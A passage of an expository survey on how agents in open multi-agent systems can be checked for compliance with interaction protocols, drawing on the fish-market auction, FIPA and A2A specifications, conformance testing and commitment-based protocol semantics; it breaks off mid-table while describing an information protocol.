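# Compliance with interaction protocols in open multi-agent systems

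## Open systems, autonomous agents and interaction protocols

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that exchange messages and act on a shared environment. Each agent chooses its own actions on behalf of a person or organisation, such as a shopper, a hospital or a bank. That person or organisation is the agent's principal, whom others could hold answerable for what the agent does. A system is open when independent parties build its agents and those agents may join or leave while it runs. Its agents can deal with one another because they share an interaction protocol, an agreed set of rules on who may or must send which message, when, and what the message binds the sender to. Compliance means breaking none of these rules in an actual run, and in an open system no single party can secure it by inspecting or repairing every agent.

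### Agents and principals

Unlike the software around it, an agent has goals and its own thread of control. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) use the term "artefacts" for the rest of the environment, which consists of resources and tools that respond when an agent uses them. Their running example is a vaccination campaign. A patient who cares for a vulnerable relative wants an early appointment near his home, while the vaccination centre has to fill its slots before thawed doses spoil, under eligibility rules that change often. Agents may act for the patient and for the medical staff, and the two sides' scheduling goals can easily differ even though everyone wants the campaign to succeed.

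The two properties of agents that matter most here are autonomy and heterogeneity. *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) treats the agents in an open system as autonomous, with few constraints on their behaviour, because their users are independent of one another, and as heterogeneous, with few constraints on their construction, because their designers are independent too. In an auction, for example, one bidder might run on hand-written rules and another on a large language model, and neither has to tell the other how it works.

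Textbooks also use "autonomy" in a slightly different sense. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic list of agent properties as its standard: autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. An autonomous agent in this sense operates without direct human intervention and controls its own actions and internal state. Some researchers doubt that agents built on language models qualify, because they depend so heavily on their prompts. This doubt hardly matters for compliance. A shopping agent that asks its principal to approve every purchase has little autonomy in the textbook sense, but to the shop it is as unconstrained as any other agent, because the shop controls neither the agent nor its principal.

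### Open and closed systems

In a closed system, one owner controls all the members. Xu (2026) notes in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* that early agent systems were often like this, with the agent inside a single application whose owner controlled the model, prompt, tool list, permissions and the machine it all ran on. If two components misunderstood each other, the owner could rewrite one of them. This is no longer possible when a user's agent seeks out a specialist agent run by another organisation, which may in turn rely on tools from elsewhere.

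Researchers use "open" in two senses. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt (2008) call a system open if its members' internal architectures are not public, its members do not necessarily share a notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions. They add that much of the literature uses the word for systems that agents may enter or leave at any time, a condition they deliberately leave out of their own definition.

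A system can be open in one sense but not the other. Suppose four rival banks each run one agent in a settlement system whose membership never changes. The system is open in the sense of Artikis and Pitt, and any of the four might cheat. In *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), simulated wildfire-fighting agents drop out as they run short of suppressant. Membership changes constantly, but all the agents run one shared policy that the researchers trained, so distrust of strangers does not arise. The hard cases for compliance combine independent builders with a changing membership, and the definition at the head of this section requires both.

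An open system can still restrict entry. Artikis and Pitt note that agents usually enter only after completing a role-assignment procedure, whose details vary with the application. This procedure can determine a newcomer's identity and role, but not how the agent will behave afterwards.

### Protocols, roles and the fish market

Venkatraman and Singh regard a protocol as a kind of standard that the members of a system must respect. A standards body may have issued it, it may have grown out of practice, or a dominant vendor may have imposed it. For their purposes, it matters only that the protocol restricts what agents do. A protocol assigns its rules to roles, such as auctioneer or bidder, that different agents can fill. The same agent might sell in the morning and bid in the afternoon, and different rules would bind it each time.

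Their main example is an auction modelled on a traditional fish market, with one auctioneer and one or more bidders. It runs as follows.

1. The auctioneer announces a bucket of fish at a certain price.
2. Each bidder answers Yes or No. A bidder who stays silent counts as having answered No.
3. If exactly one bidder answers Yes, the auctioneer sells that bidder the fish.
4. If nobody answers Yes, the auctioneer lowers the price. If more than one bidder answers Yes, the auctioneer raises it.
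5. After any change the auctioneer announces the new price, and the bidders answer again.

These rules do not specify how a bidder should value a bucket of fish, and a bidder who turns down every bargain all day breaks none of them. Venkatraman and Singh argue that a protocol should specify legal behaviour but not rational behaviour, partly because this keeps the specification short and partly because it lets designers enter agents whose rationality they cannot establish. What a bidder commits to by saying Yes is a matter for the definition of compliance.

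Auctions are one type of protocol. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes another, for sharing a single resource, with three roles. A *subject* asks for exclusive use of the resource. The *chair* grants it for a period, and may extend or revoke the grant. Only the *server* physically handles the resource. The protocol's rules consist of norms, which state what agents are obliged, forbidden or permitted to do, and rules about what Artikis calls institutional power, the capacity of an agent in a given role to bring about an official result by a certain act.

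The resource protocol shows why power and permission should be distinguished. A subject with a request already pending has no power to make another, so a second request is void and the chair ignores it. But the subject is permitted to send it, so sending it is not a violation and incurs no sanction, a penalty that the system imposes after a violation. Artikis also specifies that every action in this protocol is physically possible at every moment, so an agent can always act out of turn. The rules determine only what its act counts as and whether the agent is sanctioned.

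### Three kinds of change

An open system can change in three ways while it runs, and each unsettles a different assumption.

Agents can join and leave an open system, a property specialists call agent openness. Saleh Abadi and colleagues trace the term to a 2001 definition, which described it as the addition of agents beyond the initial set. A later refinement measured how complex it is to transform a system to add or remove an agent. Bidders can come and go fairly freely in the fish market because its rules depend on the number of Yes answers and include no list of bidders. A bidder who arrives between two announcements can answer the next one. Departure is more awkward if the bidder has just said Yes and has not yet paid.

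**A member can change while the other members still see the same name.** Its principal can replace the program that answers at its address, or give that program a new model or new instructions. The closest term in the literature is frame openness, which covers changes in an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities from any cause. Frame openness has received less attention than arrivals and departures. *PLATO* handles changes in the sets of agents and tasks but leaves frame openness for future work. It deserves more attention because members are usually trusted for their record, and after an update that record may describe a program that is no longer running.

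According to Artikis, members might need to revise a protocol during a run because many sensors in a network fail at once, strategic voters manipulate a voting procedure, or an organisation finds that it conducts its business inefficiently. In his design, members can interrupt the protocol and start a "meta" protocol, such as a vote, to decide whether to change its rules. They can also vote on changes to the voting rules, using another protocol one level up.

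Revision is usually less orderly in practice. Ghumare (2026) warns developers in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that agents from different vendors use to hand tasks to one another, broke every program written to read version 0.3 messages. The official JavaScript software kit reached version 1.0 four months after the designers had frozen the specification. The kits include a compatibility mode for the older version, but an operator should still expect to have agents on both versions during a migration. Two agents can then fail to understand each other even though each follows the rules of its own version.

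### From FIPA to language-model agents

Work on a common language for agents began before the web was an obvious place to use one. A research programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which used different message types for different acts by the sender, such as informing, requesting and promising.

Industry followed with the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). According to its founder's account, *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997), the idea dates from December 1995, a first meeting took place at Imperial College London in April 1996, and representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva on 5 September 1996. The founders had seen other bodies, including the MPEG group, successfully standardise generic technologies, and thought agents were ready for standardisation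 too. Their first specification, FIPA 97, had seven parts. Three specified how to manage agents, how agents should communicate with people and with one another, and how they should interact with other software. The other four explained how to apply the technology to travel assistance, personal assistants, audio-visual entertainment and network management.

In 1999 Venkatraman and Singh described the web as the coming platform for trading and supply chains, and complained that it enforced hardly any constraints on the agents that would use it. Such agents were slow to appear. FIPA's members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Fujitsu, and several software platforms adopted its message language, but it never got the commercial backing its founders had hoped for. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and an IEEE standards committee took its place. In 2022 Kampik and colleagues found that industrial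 use of agent-programming technology was still at an early stage and that FIPA's standards were largely neglected.

Language models changed how developers build agents. Earlier developers wrote an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with agents whose behaviour comes from a model's training, which a developer then steers with prompts, memory and access to tools. Such agents can talk to one another in ordinary language, which makes them more flexible but brings back an ambiguity that the formal languages of the 1990s had kept out. Their internal workings are also far harder to understand, even for the people who deploy them. Some veterans of the field regard "agentic AI" as a new label for an old subject, and they have a good case as far as openness is concerned.

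Shared protocols followed quickly. Google announced the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. A year after the announcement, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations and working deployments in several industries. In August 2026 the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and databases. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) explains that an agent requesting work through A2A sees the result but not the reasoning, memory or tools behind it. A2A thus hides agents' internals by design, which Artikis and Pitt (2008) gave as the first characteristic of an open system.

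### What agents now do for one another

The most established use is delegation, in which one agent passes a task to another and waits for the result. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The number of backers and sectors does not show how much of this traffic is between strangers rather than firms that already have contracts with each other.

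Purchases are newer and still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had tried AI for some shopping task, but 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Payments also add further rules, because a separate protocol alongside A2A governs their authorisation. A third kind of interaction is the use of shared resources, such as a document that several agents edit or a clinic's stock of vaccine, where one member's overuse leaves less for the others.

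If two bidders in the fish market answer Yes and the auctioneer sells to a favourite instead of raising the price, the other members can respond in roughly four ways. They can *detect* the breach by having a monitor, meaning whoever observes behaviour and decides whether an agent broke a rule, compare the sale with the answers that preceded it. They can *prevent* it by routing every message through a component that lets a sale take effect only when there was exactly one Yes. They can *punish* the auctioneer afterwards with a fine or exclusion, which works only if somebody has noticed the breach and the auctioneer cannot return under another name. Or they can *reward* good conduct, by paying members who keep watch or by making an honest record so valuable that an auctioneer would not risk it for one sale.

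## Why openness makes compliance the central question

A protocol is useful to an agent only if the other agents follow it. A bidder in the fish market says Yes because it expects to get the fish at the announced price. If auctioneers routinely sold to favourites, knowing the rules would help the bidder little. Venkatraman and Singh conclude that, to work correctly, an open system needs both a standard protocol and somebody to ensure that agents follow it.

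1. In a closed system, the designer controls every agent and can verify each one before the system runs.
2. In an open system, outsiders cannot read an agent's code, and its principal may change that code at any time.
3. The agents serve different interests, so some of them gain by breaking the rules.
4. A member can leave before the consequences of a violation reach it.

If these premises hold, publishing a protocol does little to ensure that agents comply with it. Nobody can vouch for a stranger's agent in advance, so the other members have to judge its behaviour while the system runs. Since some agents gain by cheating, the members also have to influence that behaviour before the cheating agents leave. But each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections are serious.

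### Verifying agents in advance

Designers verify an agent to establish its conformance, which means that every run its design or code can produce complies with the protocol. Compliance is a property of a single run, so an agent can comply in many runs without being conformant. Designers usually verify conformance by model checking. They use the program to build a model of the states the system can reach, and an algorithm determines whether the protocol's rules hold in that model. If the rules do not hold, the designers correct the program and check again.

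Changing membership can make it impossible to verify a system in advance, even when every agent's code is known. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems in which every agent runs the same known program but agents come and go. In one of their examples, trains share a tunnel that admits one at a time, and the designer wants to show that a train in the tunnel always knows no other train is there. They proved that no algorithm can answer such questions for every such system. Their proof shows that these systems can imitate an abstract computer whose counters may lose value at any moment. The agents present store the counts, and a departure reduces one. They also found a restricted class of systems for which a procedure always gives an answer.

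Language models weaken the first premise in another way, because an owner can control a model's prompt and tools but cannot prove what it will do. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no method that at once gave correct verdicts, recognized every safe plan, handled large tasks and left the agent useful. Even stating the rules formally is hard. On one benchmark, language models kept the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. These figures could easily change, since the reviewers gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. The owner of a closed system can still repair or switch off any component, which for these agents is a more dependable advantage than proof.

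### Testing before entry

One obvious response to the second premise is to test new agents before admitting them. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2006), in *A Priori Conformance Verification for Guaranteeing Interoperability in Open Environments*, worked out what such a test requires. They represent both the role and the agent's program as finite automata, which are diagrams of states connected by messages sent or received. The tester follows the two diagrams together from the start and checks three things at each point.

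- The role must allow every message that the agent can send there.
- The agent must be able to handle every message that the role can receive there.
- If the role can still bring the conversation to an end, so can the agent.

A program need not send every message its role allows, but it must be able to handle every message the role can receive. In the fish market, a bidder program that always answers No would conform, although the role also allows Yes, while one that sometimes answers Maybe would not. An auctioneer that can process a Maybe would conform, because no conformant bidder will send one, but an auctioneer that cannot process a No would not. Comparing lists of possible conversations would miss some faults. Suppose an auctioneer program decides, before the bidders answer, whether to accept only a Yes or only a No. It can produce every conversation the role allows, yet it will sometimes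 get stuck when the other answer arrives.

Baldoni and colleagues proved that if every agent passes the test for its role, the agents will produce only legal conversations and can always bring them to a legal end. This suits an open system because each agent can be tested separately against its own role. However, the theorem assumes that all the agents have passed. The ability to process a Maybe message is harmless when every bidder conforms, but the theorem no longer applies once a nonconformant bidder sends one.

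The tester also needs an automaton covering everything the agent might do. Baldoni and colleagues assume that someone has already extracted it from the program, though they acknowledge that some services do not publish their behaviour. Venkatraman and Singh treat this as the normal case, since vendors may regard their designs as trade secrets. A developer could run the test privately and announce the result, but everyone else would have to take the developer's word for it. An independent certifier could inspect the code in confidence, but members would still need some assurance that the program now running is the one the certifier inspected.

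Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Type Checking for Protocol Role Enactments via Commitments*, present a much lighter check. They test an agent each time it takes up a role, because agents gain and lose abilities. They describe a role by its commitments, which are public obligations of one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring about a stated condition. The agent declares its behaviours and the event each brings about. For every commitment it might owe, it must have behaviours that would fulfil the commitment when carried out in the right order. For every commitment that others might owe it, it must be able to trigger the commitment, make it lapse or release the debtor.

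Suppose a seller must either pack an item and mail it, or hand it to a shipper and send the customer the tracking number. An agent that can pack and hand over the item, but cannot send a tracking number, fails the check. The check relies on what the agent declares, and in the working version the programmer adds these declarations to the code as labels. A behaviour labelled "mail" would therefore pass the check even if it mailed nothing. Baldoni and colleagues also state that an agent that really can meet a commitment may still violate it.

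In an earlier illustration of the same point, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues compare a protocol to the official language of a summer school (*Conformance and Interoperability in Open Enviroments*, a companion to the 2006 paper). The registration form requires English. Leon speaks it and qualifies, but communication still breaks down if he decides to speak Dutch.

Testers who cannot see an agent's code can still put the agent through trial runs. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) calls for test suites and certification so that the label "A2A-compatible" would describe how an agent behaves as well as the syntax of its messages. Venkatraman and Singh had already pointed out that trial runs can reveal violations but can never prove that an agent conforms, because it may act differently in other circumstances. An auctioneer could treat strangers fairly in a thousand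 trial auctions and then favour a friend in the next. Certifying protocols one by one also leaves a gap, because security properties that hold for each protocol separately can fail when the protocols share infrastructure. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for securing traffic between agents, adopts this observation as part of its threat model.

Venkatraman and Singh's reply is decisive against certification by trial, but it does not apply to the automaton test, which covers every possible run. However, that test requires code that owners may withhold or replace. Pre-entry checks are still useful because they keep out agents that cannot follow the protocol. Members then have to observe the admitted agents' behaviour to find out whether they do follow it.

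### Error, misunderstanding and strategy

The third premise rests on the members' lack of a shared goal. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, infer from this that members may fail to follow the specification or choose not to. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods online, in which a merchant may over-advertise its goods and a consumer may send a payment order that does not clear.

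Compliance matters even if most members are well disposed, as most customers and shopkeepers are, because some may still gain by cheating. Well-intentioned members also make mistakes, and small failure rates add up. If ten agents take part in a transaction and each independently complies 99 times out of 100, about one transaction in ten will contain a violation.

The payment order that does not clear could have any of three causes. One is *error*, where the consumer's agent knew what it owed and meant to pay but lost track of its balance. Language models also make errors. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model's plan can read fluently and still break a rule about the order of steps, such as one requiring authentication before access to data. The remedy is to notify the agent, let it try again and have its principal repair the program. A fine cannot correct the program, but it may persuade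 the principal to repair it.

The violation could come from a misunderstanding. Perhaps the merchant quoted a price in pounds and the consumer's agent read it as dollars, so the account held too little. Both agents would then believe they had complied, and repairing one of them may not help, because the next merchant's agent could make the same mistake in reverse. The remedy is to change the protocol so that it states the currency, gives both sides a shared definition, and requires an acknowledgement that repeats the terms. An agent may also never have learned of the rule it broke, since Artikis and Sergot note that members may not know all the constraints that apply to them.

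Or it could be a *strategic violation*, in which the agent understood the price, could have paid it, and hoped to get the goods before anyone noticed. This agent would have passed any test of its abilities, and neither a reminder nor a clearer message format will change its behavior. The other members have to remove the opportunity to cheat or ensure that cheating leaves the agent worse off. Experiments described in later sections cast doubt on written instructions as a remedy when the agent is a language model.

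The merchant sees the same thing in all three cases. It can only infer what the other agent intended, and a strategic violator has good reason to claim it made a mistake. Venkatraman and Singh list three things a wronged agent might do: ask the violator to honour its commitments, report it to the wider system, which might penalise it, or warn other agents. It makes sense to try these in order, because a request takes little effort and may be enough to resolve an honest failure. But this lets every cheat violate once without penalty, or once under each name it can use. A system could instead penalise every violation, whatever its cause. That would give principals a strong reason to test their agents before entry, but it might also deter honest newcomers whose software is not yet reliable.

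### Principals who can be sued

The fourth premise is the weakest as a general claim. The four rival banks in the previous section's settlement system know one another, have signed contracts and will still be operating next year. If one bank's agent cheats, the others can sue that bank, and switching off the agent does not end the bank's liability.

Legal liability works here because the principal has a known name, a court can reach it, and the sum is worth a lawsuit. Many agent transactions will fail at least one of these conditions. The price of a bucket of fish, for example, would not justify a lawyer's fees. Kampik and colleagues observe that use of the web may cross jurisdictions. An agent can also stop responding without formally leaving. A system's rules might forbid withdrawal while a debt is outstanding, but they cannot force the agent to respond, and its principal may already have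 re-entered under a new name.

Where the law does reach, being able to sue principals makes punishment easier, but it does not replace checking at run time. Guerin and Pitt (2003) argue in *Verification and Compliance Testing* that principals need verification and compliance testing before they can delegate legally binding contracts to agents. A court needs evidence of what the agents did, and someone has to collect it as they act. Venkatraman and Singh suggest certified message logs for a similar case, where a wronged agent asks the system to penalise another. The fourth premise matters most where members are anonymous and each transaction is small.

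### What compliance leaves out

*Authentication* establishes who sent a message. Venkatraman and Singh treat it as separate from correct behaviour. An authenticated auctioneer can still sell to a favourite, although the bidders will know who cheated them. A bidder that refuses to identify itself may still be willing to follow every rule of the auction.

*Security* is broader and includes keeping outsiders from reading or altering messages. Encryption hides messages in transit whether the auctioneer's sale is honest or dishonest. A security breach can also wrong a bidder without violating the protocol. If a thief steals a bidder's credentials, says Yes once and pays promptly, the messages break no rule of the fish market.

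Compliance also differs from *good outcomes*. The bidder who turns down every bargain complies, and in Venkatraman and Singh's formal version of the fish market, so does an auctioneer who raises the price when nobody wants the fish. A violation can also go unnoticed because everything turns out well. Baldoni and colleagues describe a role that must wait for one message and then for another from a different sender. A program that takes them in the opposite order can complete its exchanges with both partners, but the conversation still violates the protocol. If the messages were a payment and an instruction to ship, the customer would get the goods and the seller would get the money, and only someone who compared the order of events with the protocol would notice the violation.

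A compliant run can also harm people who take no part in it. Suppose every agent in the vaccination campaign follows the booking protocol, and the fastest agents take all the early appointments within a second of their release. Patients without an agent then wait for weeks, and a monitor that checks the run against the protocol finds no violation.

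## What it means to comply: message format, message order and commitments

An agent can fail to comply in message format, message order or commitments. A bidder in the fish market who answers Maybe has sent a message that the protocol does not contain. One who answers Yes before the auctioneer has named a price has sent a valid message too early. One who answers Yes at the right moment, takes the fish and never pays has broken a commitment, even though the format and order were correct. A monitor can check a message's format from that message alone, but to judge whether a commitment was broken, it needs information about what the message meant and what happened afterwards.

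### Format: what A2A specifies

The designers of A2A froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. According to Ghumare, it standardises four kinds of object.

- An *agent card* is a file in which an agent describes itself: its name, its skills, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A *task* is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
- A *message* carries text, files or structured data.
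- An *artifact* is something the task produced, such as a document.

An agent can publish its card at a standard location on its own web domain and may sign it. The signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, lets a reader verify that nobody has changed the card, but not that its claims are true. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the standard's definitions, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". An agent that lists translation as a skill and translates badly therefore breaks no rule of A2A. The rules are stricter for technical features. If a card does not declare streaming (sending live updates), the agent must answer any request for it with a specific error.

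The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines eleven operations, such as sending a message, looking up a task and asking an agent to cancel one. It also defines the states a task can be in.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The agent is processing it |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the client |
| Authentication required | Somebody must authenticate before work goes on |
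| Completed | The task has finished successfully |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to perform the task |

A ninth value covers tasks whose state is unknown. The last four states in the table are final, and a client that sends a further message to a finished task gets an error. An agent that streams updates on a task must send the task itself first, keep events in order and close the stream when the task reaches a final state. A2A's rules about order therefore cover the life of a task but not the business transaction behind it. For example, they don't specify whether a customer pays before or after delivery.

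The agent itself reports a task as "completed". Since A2A hides the agent's internals, the client has little to judge by except the artifact, which is valid if it contains at least one part. An agent asked to translate a forty-page contract could return one page, mark the task completed and still comply. The "rejected" state constrains the agent even less. Google Cloud notes that an agent may reject a task at the outset or later, once it determines that it can't or won't proceed. An agent can therefore accept a task, keep the client waiting for a week and then reject it, and still comply.

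Whether an agent has broken a promise depends on what it promised, but A2A tasks have no standard fields for terms such as a price, a deadline or a penalty. These can only go in free-form metadata or in an extension that both sides support. This is reasonable for a general standard, since a vaccination centre and a fish auctioneer need to make different promises. But a client should take the label "A2A-compliant" as assurance only about how an agent handles messages.

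### Order: why fixed sequences are too strict

Venkatraman and Singh specify message order with a *skeleton* for each role, which outlines how an agent in that role may behave. A skeleton is looser than the more obvious choice, a state machine like the automata that testers use to check conformance. For example, a bidder may not bid before the auctioneer advertises a price, because until then nobody could tell what the bid was for. An agent that departs from its skeleton violates the protocol even if it keeps its commitments.

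A protocol needs some rules about message order, but it is easy to impose too many. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) considers a purchase in which a buyer requests an item, the seller ships it and the buyer pays. If the protocol fixes that sequence, a buyer who pays before the item ships violates it, even though the seller is unlikely to object.

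Allowing both payment then shipment and shipment then payment is difficult. One agent has to choose a sequence and the other has to follow, but the buyer may send the payment just as the seller sends the shipment. Each has then started a different sequence without knowing it. Chopra and colleagues compared five protocol languages and found that three reject such a protocol as impossible to carry out. A fourth can express both sequences but not the case where the messages cross, because it assumes that sending and receiving happen at the same time. The fifth can express all three cases and does not define a protocol by listing sequences.

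### Meaning: why beliefs and intentions cannot be checked

The seller in that purchase cares more about getting paid than about the order of the messages. A rule about payment has to specify what the buyer's messages commit the buyer to do.

Designers of the early agent languages defined a message by its sender's beliefs and intentions. An auctioneer that announces that the fish is fresh therefore complies only if it believes this, and a monitor would have to find the belief inside the auctioneer's program. Venkatraman and Singh rule this method out for open systems because outsiders do not know the internal representations to which beliefs and intentions correspond. The program might contain nothing recognisable as a belief, and if it runs on a language model, even its builder may be unable to tell whether it does.

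Some researchers tried to define commitments between agents by *mutual belief*, in which each party believes something, each believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh gives three arguments against this in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, an essay on two decades of work on the subject.

1. Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, only to stop her from taking another offer, and Alessia sees through it. There is no mutual belief that Bianca will deliver. Bianca has still made the offer, and Alessia can complain if she goes back on it.
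2. A doubt at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe" would destroy the mutual belief. Promises in real life survive such doubts.
3. Agents cannot in general create mutual belief by exchanging messages that may take any length of time to arrive.

Singh instead treats a commitment as a public fact, created by what an agent communicates under the conventions of its setting. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, though it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If 20 passengers don't turn up, it breaks no commitment. A friend who promises a lift to the airport and forgets breaks a commitment, even if he is trustworthy. An observer can judge both cases without knowing anyone's goals or intentions.

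The disadvantage of this definition is that it ignores sincerity. An auctioneer who advertises a price without intending to honour it still complies if nobody bids. Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose work on the social psychology of commitment influenced the field, ties commitments much more closely to beliefs and goals. His approach may well give a better account of what people mean by a promise, but a monitor can't inspect the beliefs and goals of strangers' software, so it would have nothing to check. That seems to me a decisive drawback in an open system.

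### Commitments and their operations

Venkatraman and Singh write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, context, condition). The context is usually the system in which the debtor makes the promise, such as a marketplace that can penalise a seller who fails to ship. A bidder's promise might be C(bidder, auctioneer, fish market, the bidder pays 40).

Most promises in trade are conditional. Baldoni, Baroglio and Marengo, in *Commitment-based Protocols with Behavioral Rules and Correctness Properties of MAS*, omit the context and write C(x, y, r, p), meaning that x is committed to y to bring about p if r holds. The commitment is *detached* once r holds and *discharged* once p holds. By Singh's definition, an agent complies with a protocol if no run ends with the agent owing an undischarged detached commitment. Deciding when a monitor may treat a run as ended is a separate problem of detection.

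Agents can do six things with a commitment.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The commitment comes into existence |
| Discharge | The debtor | The debtor brings about the condition |
| Cancel | The debtor | The debtor revokes the commitment, and may owe something else instead |
| Release | The creditor or the context | The debtor no longer owes anything, without having succeeded or failed |
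| Delegate | The debtor or the context | Another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | The creditor or the context | Another agent becomes the creditor |

Most of these operations take a single message. Delegating takes two, because the old debtor must tell both the new debtor and the creditor. Assigning can take three. If the debtor fulfills the commitment to the old creditor just as that creditor is assigning it to a new one, the old creditor has to forward the debtor's message to the new creditor. Venkatraman and Singh prove that, with these message patterns, a creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the message that resolves it.

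Castelfranchi would require the creditor to accept a commitment before it is created. Otherwise, a threat to harm somebody could count as a commitment. Singh replies that an unwilling creditor can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it. He adds that a shop's offer is valid while the customer silently considers it. Singh's view is more convincing for trade, where a seller who has made an offer is already bound in some way before anybody answers.

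A *metacommitment* is a commitment about other commitments. Venkatraman and Singh define a protocol as a set of metacommitments for its roles, together with a list of how each message affects commitments. In the fish market, advertising a price commits the auctioneer to make another commitment, to deliver the fish, if exactly one bidder says Yes. Saying Yes commits a bidder to pay the price if it gets the fish. Saying No doesn't affect commitments and only helps establish the number of bids.

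Their sample run has two bidders. The auctioneer first asks 50, and both say No.

| Next event | What the agents owe afterwards |
|---|---|
| The auctioneer announces 40 | The auctioneer must promise the fish to a sole bidder at 40 |
| Bidder 1 says Yes, Bidder 2 stays silent | The auctioneer must promise and deliver the fish to Bidder 1, who must pay 40 on getting it |
| The auctioneer delivers the fish | Bidder 1 must pay 40 |
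| Bidder 1 pays | Nobody owes anything |

The auctioneer is in violation if it never promises the fish to Bidder 1, and equally if it promises the fish and never delivers.

Two more metacommitments deal with exceptions. The market releases the auctioneer if more than one bidder says Yes, and releases a bidder from paying if the fish is spoiled. Under the first, an auctioneer who gets two Yes answers no longer owes the fish to anyone, so it breaks no commitment by selling to a favourite. The designer needs a different kind of rule to forbid this, for instance in the auctioneer's skeleton.

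### Rules that define acts and rules that regulate them

The philosopher John Searle distinguished *constitutive* rules, which define what an act counts as, from *regulative* rules, which govern acts that people could perform without the rules. For example, "Saying Yes counts as promising to pay" is a constitutive rule, and "The auctioneer must raise the price after two Yes answers" is a regulative one. Institutional power and permission differ in much the same way in the resource-sharing protocol.

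An agent cannot violate a purely constitutive rule. If a bystander with no role in the auction shouts "Yes", the shout does not count as a bid. Violations require a regulative rule, and Baldoni and colleagues observe that commitment protocols usually have only one, which requires agents to discharge their commitments.

Norms include regulative rules of every kind. Singh accepts that an active commitment corresponds to an obligation owed to a particular agent, but he lists several differences. Agents can delegate, assign or release a commitment. It belongs to a context and has no moral overtones. Most importantly, it arises from something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation on an agent that never agreed to it. For example, a ban on selling spoiled fish could bind an auctioneer who had promised nobody that the fish was fresh. Commitments are easier to trace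 to a responsible agent, but a system that relied on them alone could protect only agents who had been promised something.

### Can commitments express a required order?

Compliance sometimes depends on the order of events. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, give the example of an insurer that reimburses a patient for a procedure only if the patient obtained approval first. An ordinary conditional commitment does not express this order, because a patient who had the procedure and then obtained approval would also meet both conditions.

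Their first remedy is to add explicit rules about order to the protocol. The rule "paid before sent" means that the goods cannot count as sent until the customer has paid. In temporal logic it is ¬sent U paid, where U is a weak "until" that does not require payment ever to happen. The rule applies to the effects of actions, not the actions themselves, so if the seller starts to accept credit cards as well as cash, the designer can add one new action with the effect "paid" without changing the rule. The seller can still ship early and risk a sanction. Some earlier designs made shipping impossible before payment, which Marengo and colleagues reject because it takes the decision away from the agent.

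Baldoni and colleagues also argue that nested commitments cannot replace such rules. A merchant could commit to making a commitment to sell whenever a customer commits to buy, but nothing obliges the merchant to take on that outer commitment. With a public rule, the customer knows its rights before the interaction starts. This argument is weaker against Venkatraman and Singh, because under their definition the metacommitments are part of the protocol and an agent takes them on when it adopts a role.

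A bare rule about order does not determine who is at fault when the order is violated. If a physician's referral must precede a surgeon's procedure and the surgeon operates first, the physician could be at fault for being late or the surgeon for being early. The second remedy in Marengo and colleagues is to put the order inside a commitment, C(x, y, ⊤, a before b), where ⊤ means that the commitment is unconditional. This makes x liable if the order is violated. Before agreeing, x should make sure that it has enough control over both events, through its own actions or through what others have committed to do for it. A surgeon can refuse to operate without a referral but cannot produce one, and so would be wise to obtain a commitment from the physician first.

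*Information protocols* instead derive message order from what each sender needs to know. The fifth language that Chopra and colleagues evaluated, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), takes this approach. For each message, the designer lists the information its sender must already have and the information the message creates. One of Chopra and colleagues' purchase protocols works roughly as follows.

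| Message | Sender must know | Message creates |
|---|---|---|
| Request | | order number, item |
| Offer | order number, item | price |
| Accept | order number, item, price | decision, address |
| Reject | order number, item, price | decision, outcome |
| Deliver | order number, item, address | drop-off |
| Payment | order number, price, drop-off | outcome |

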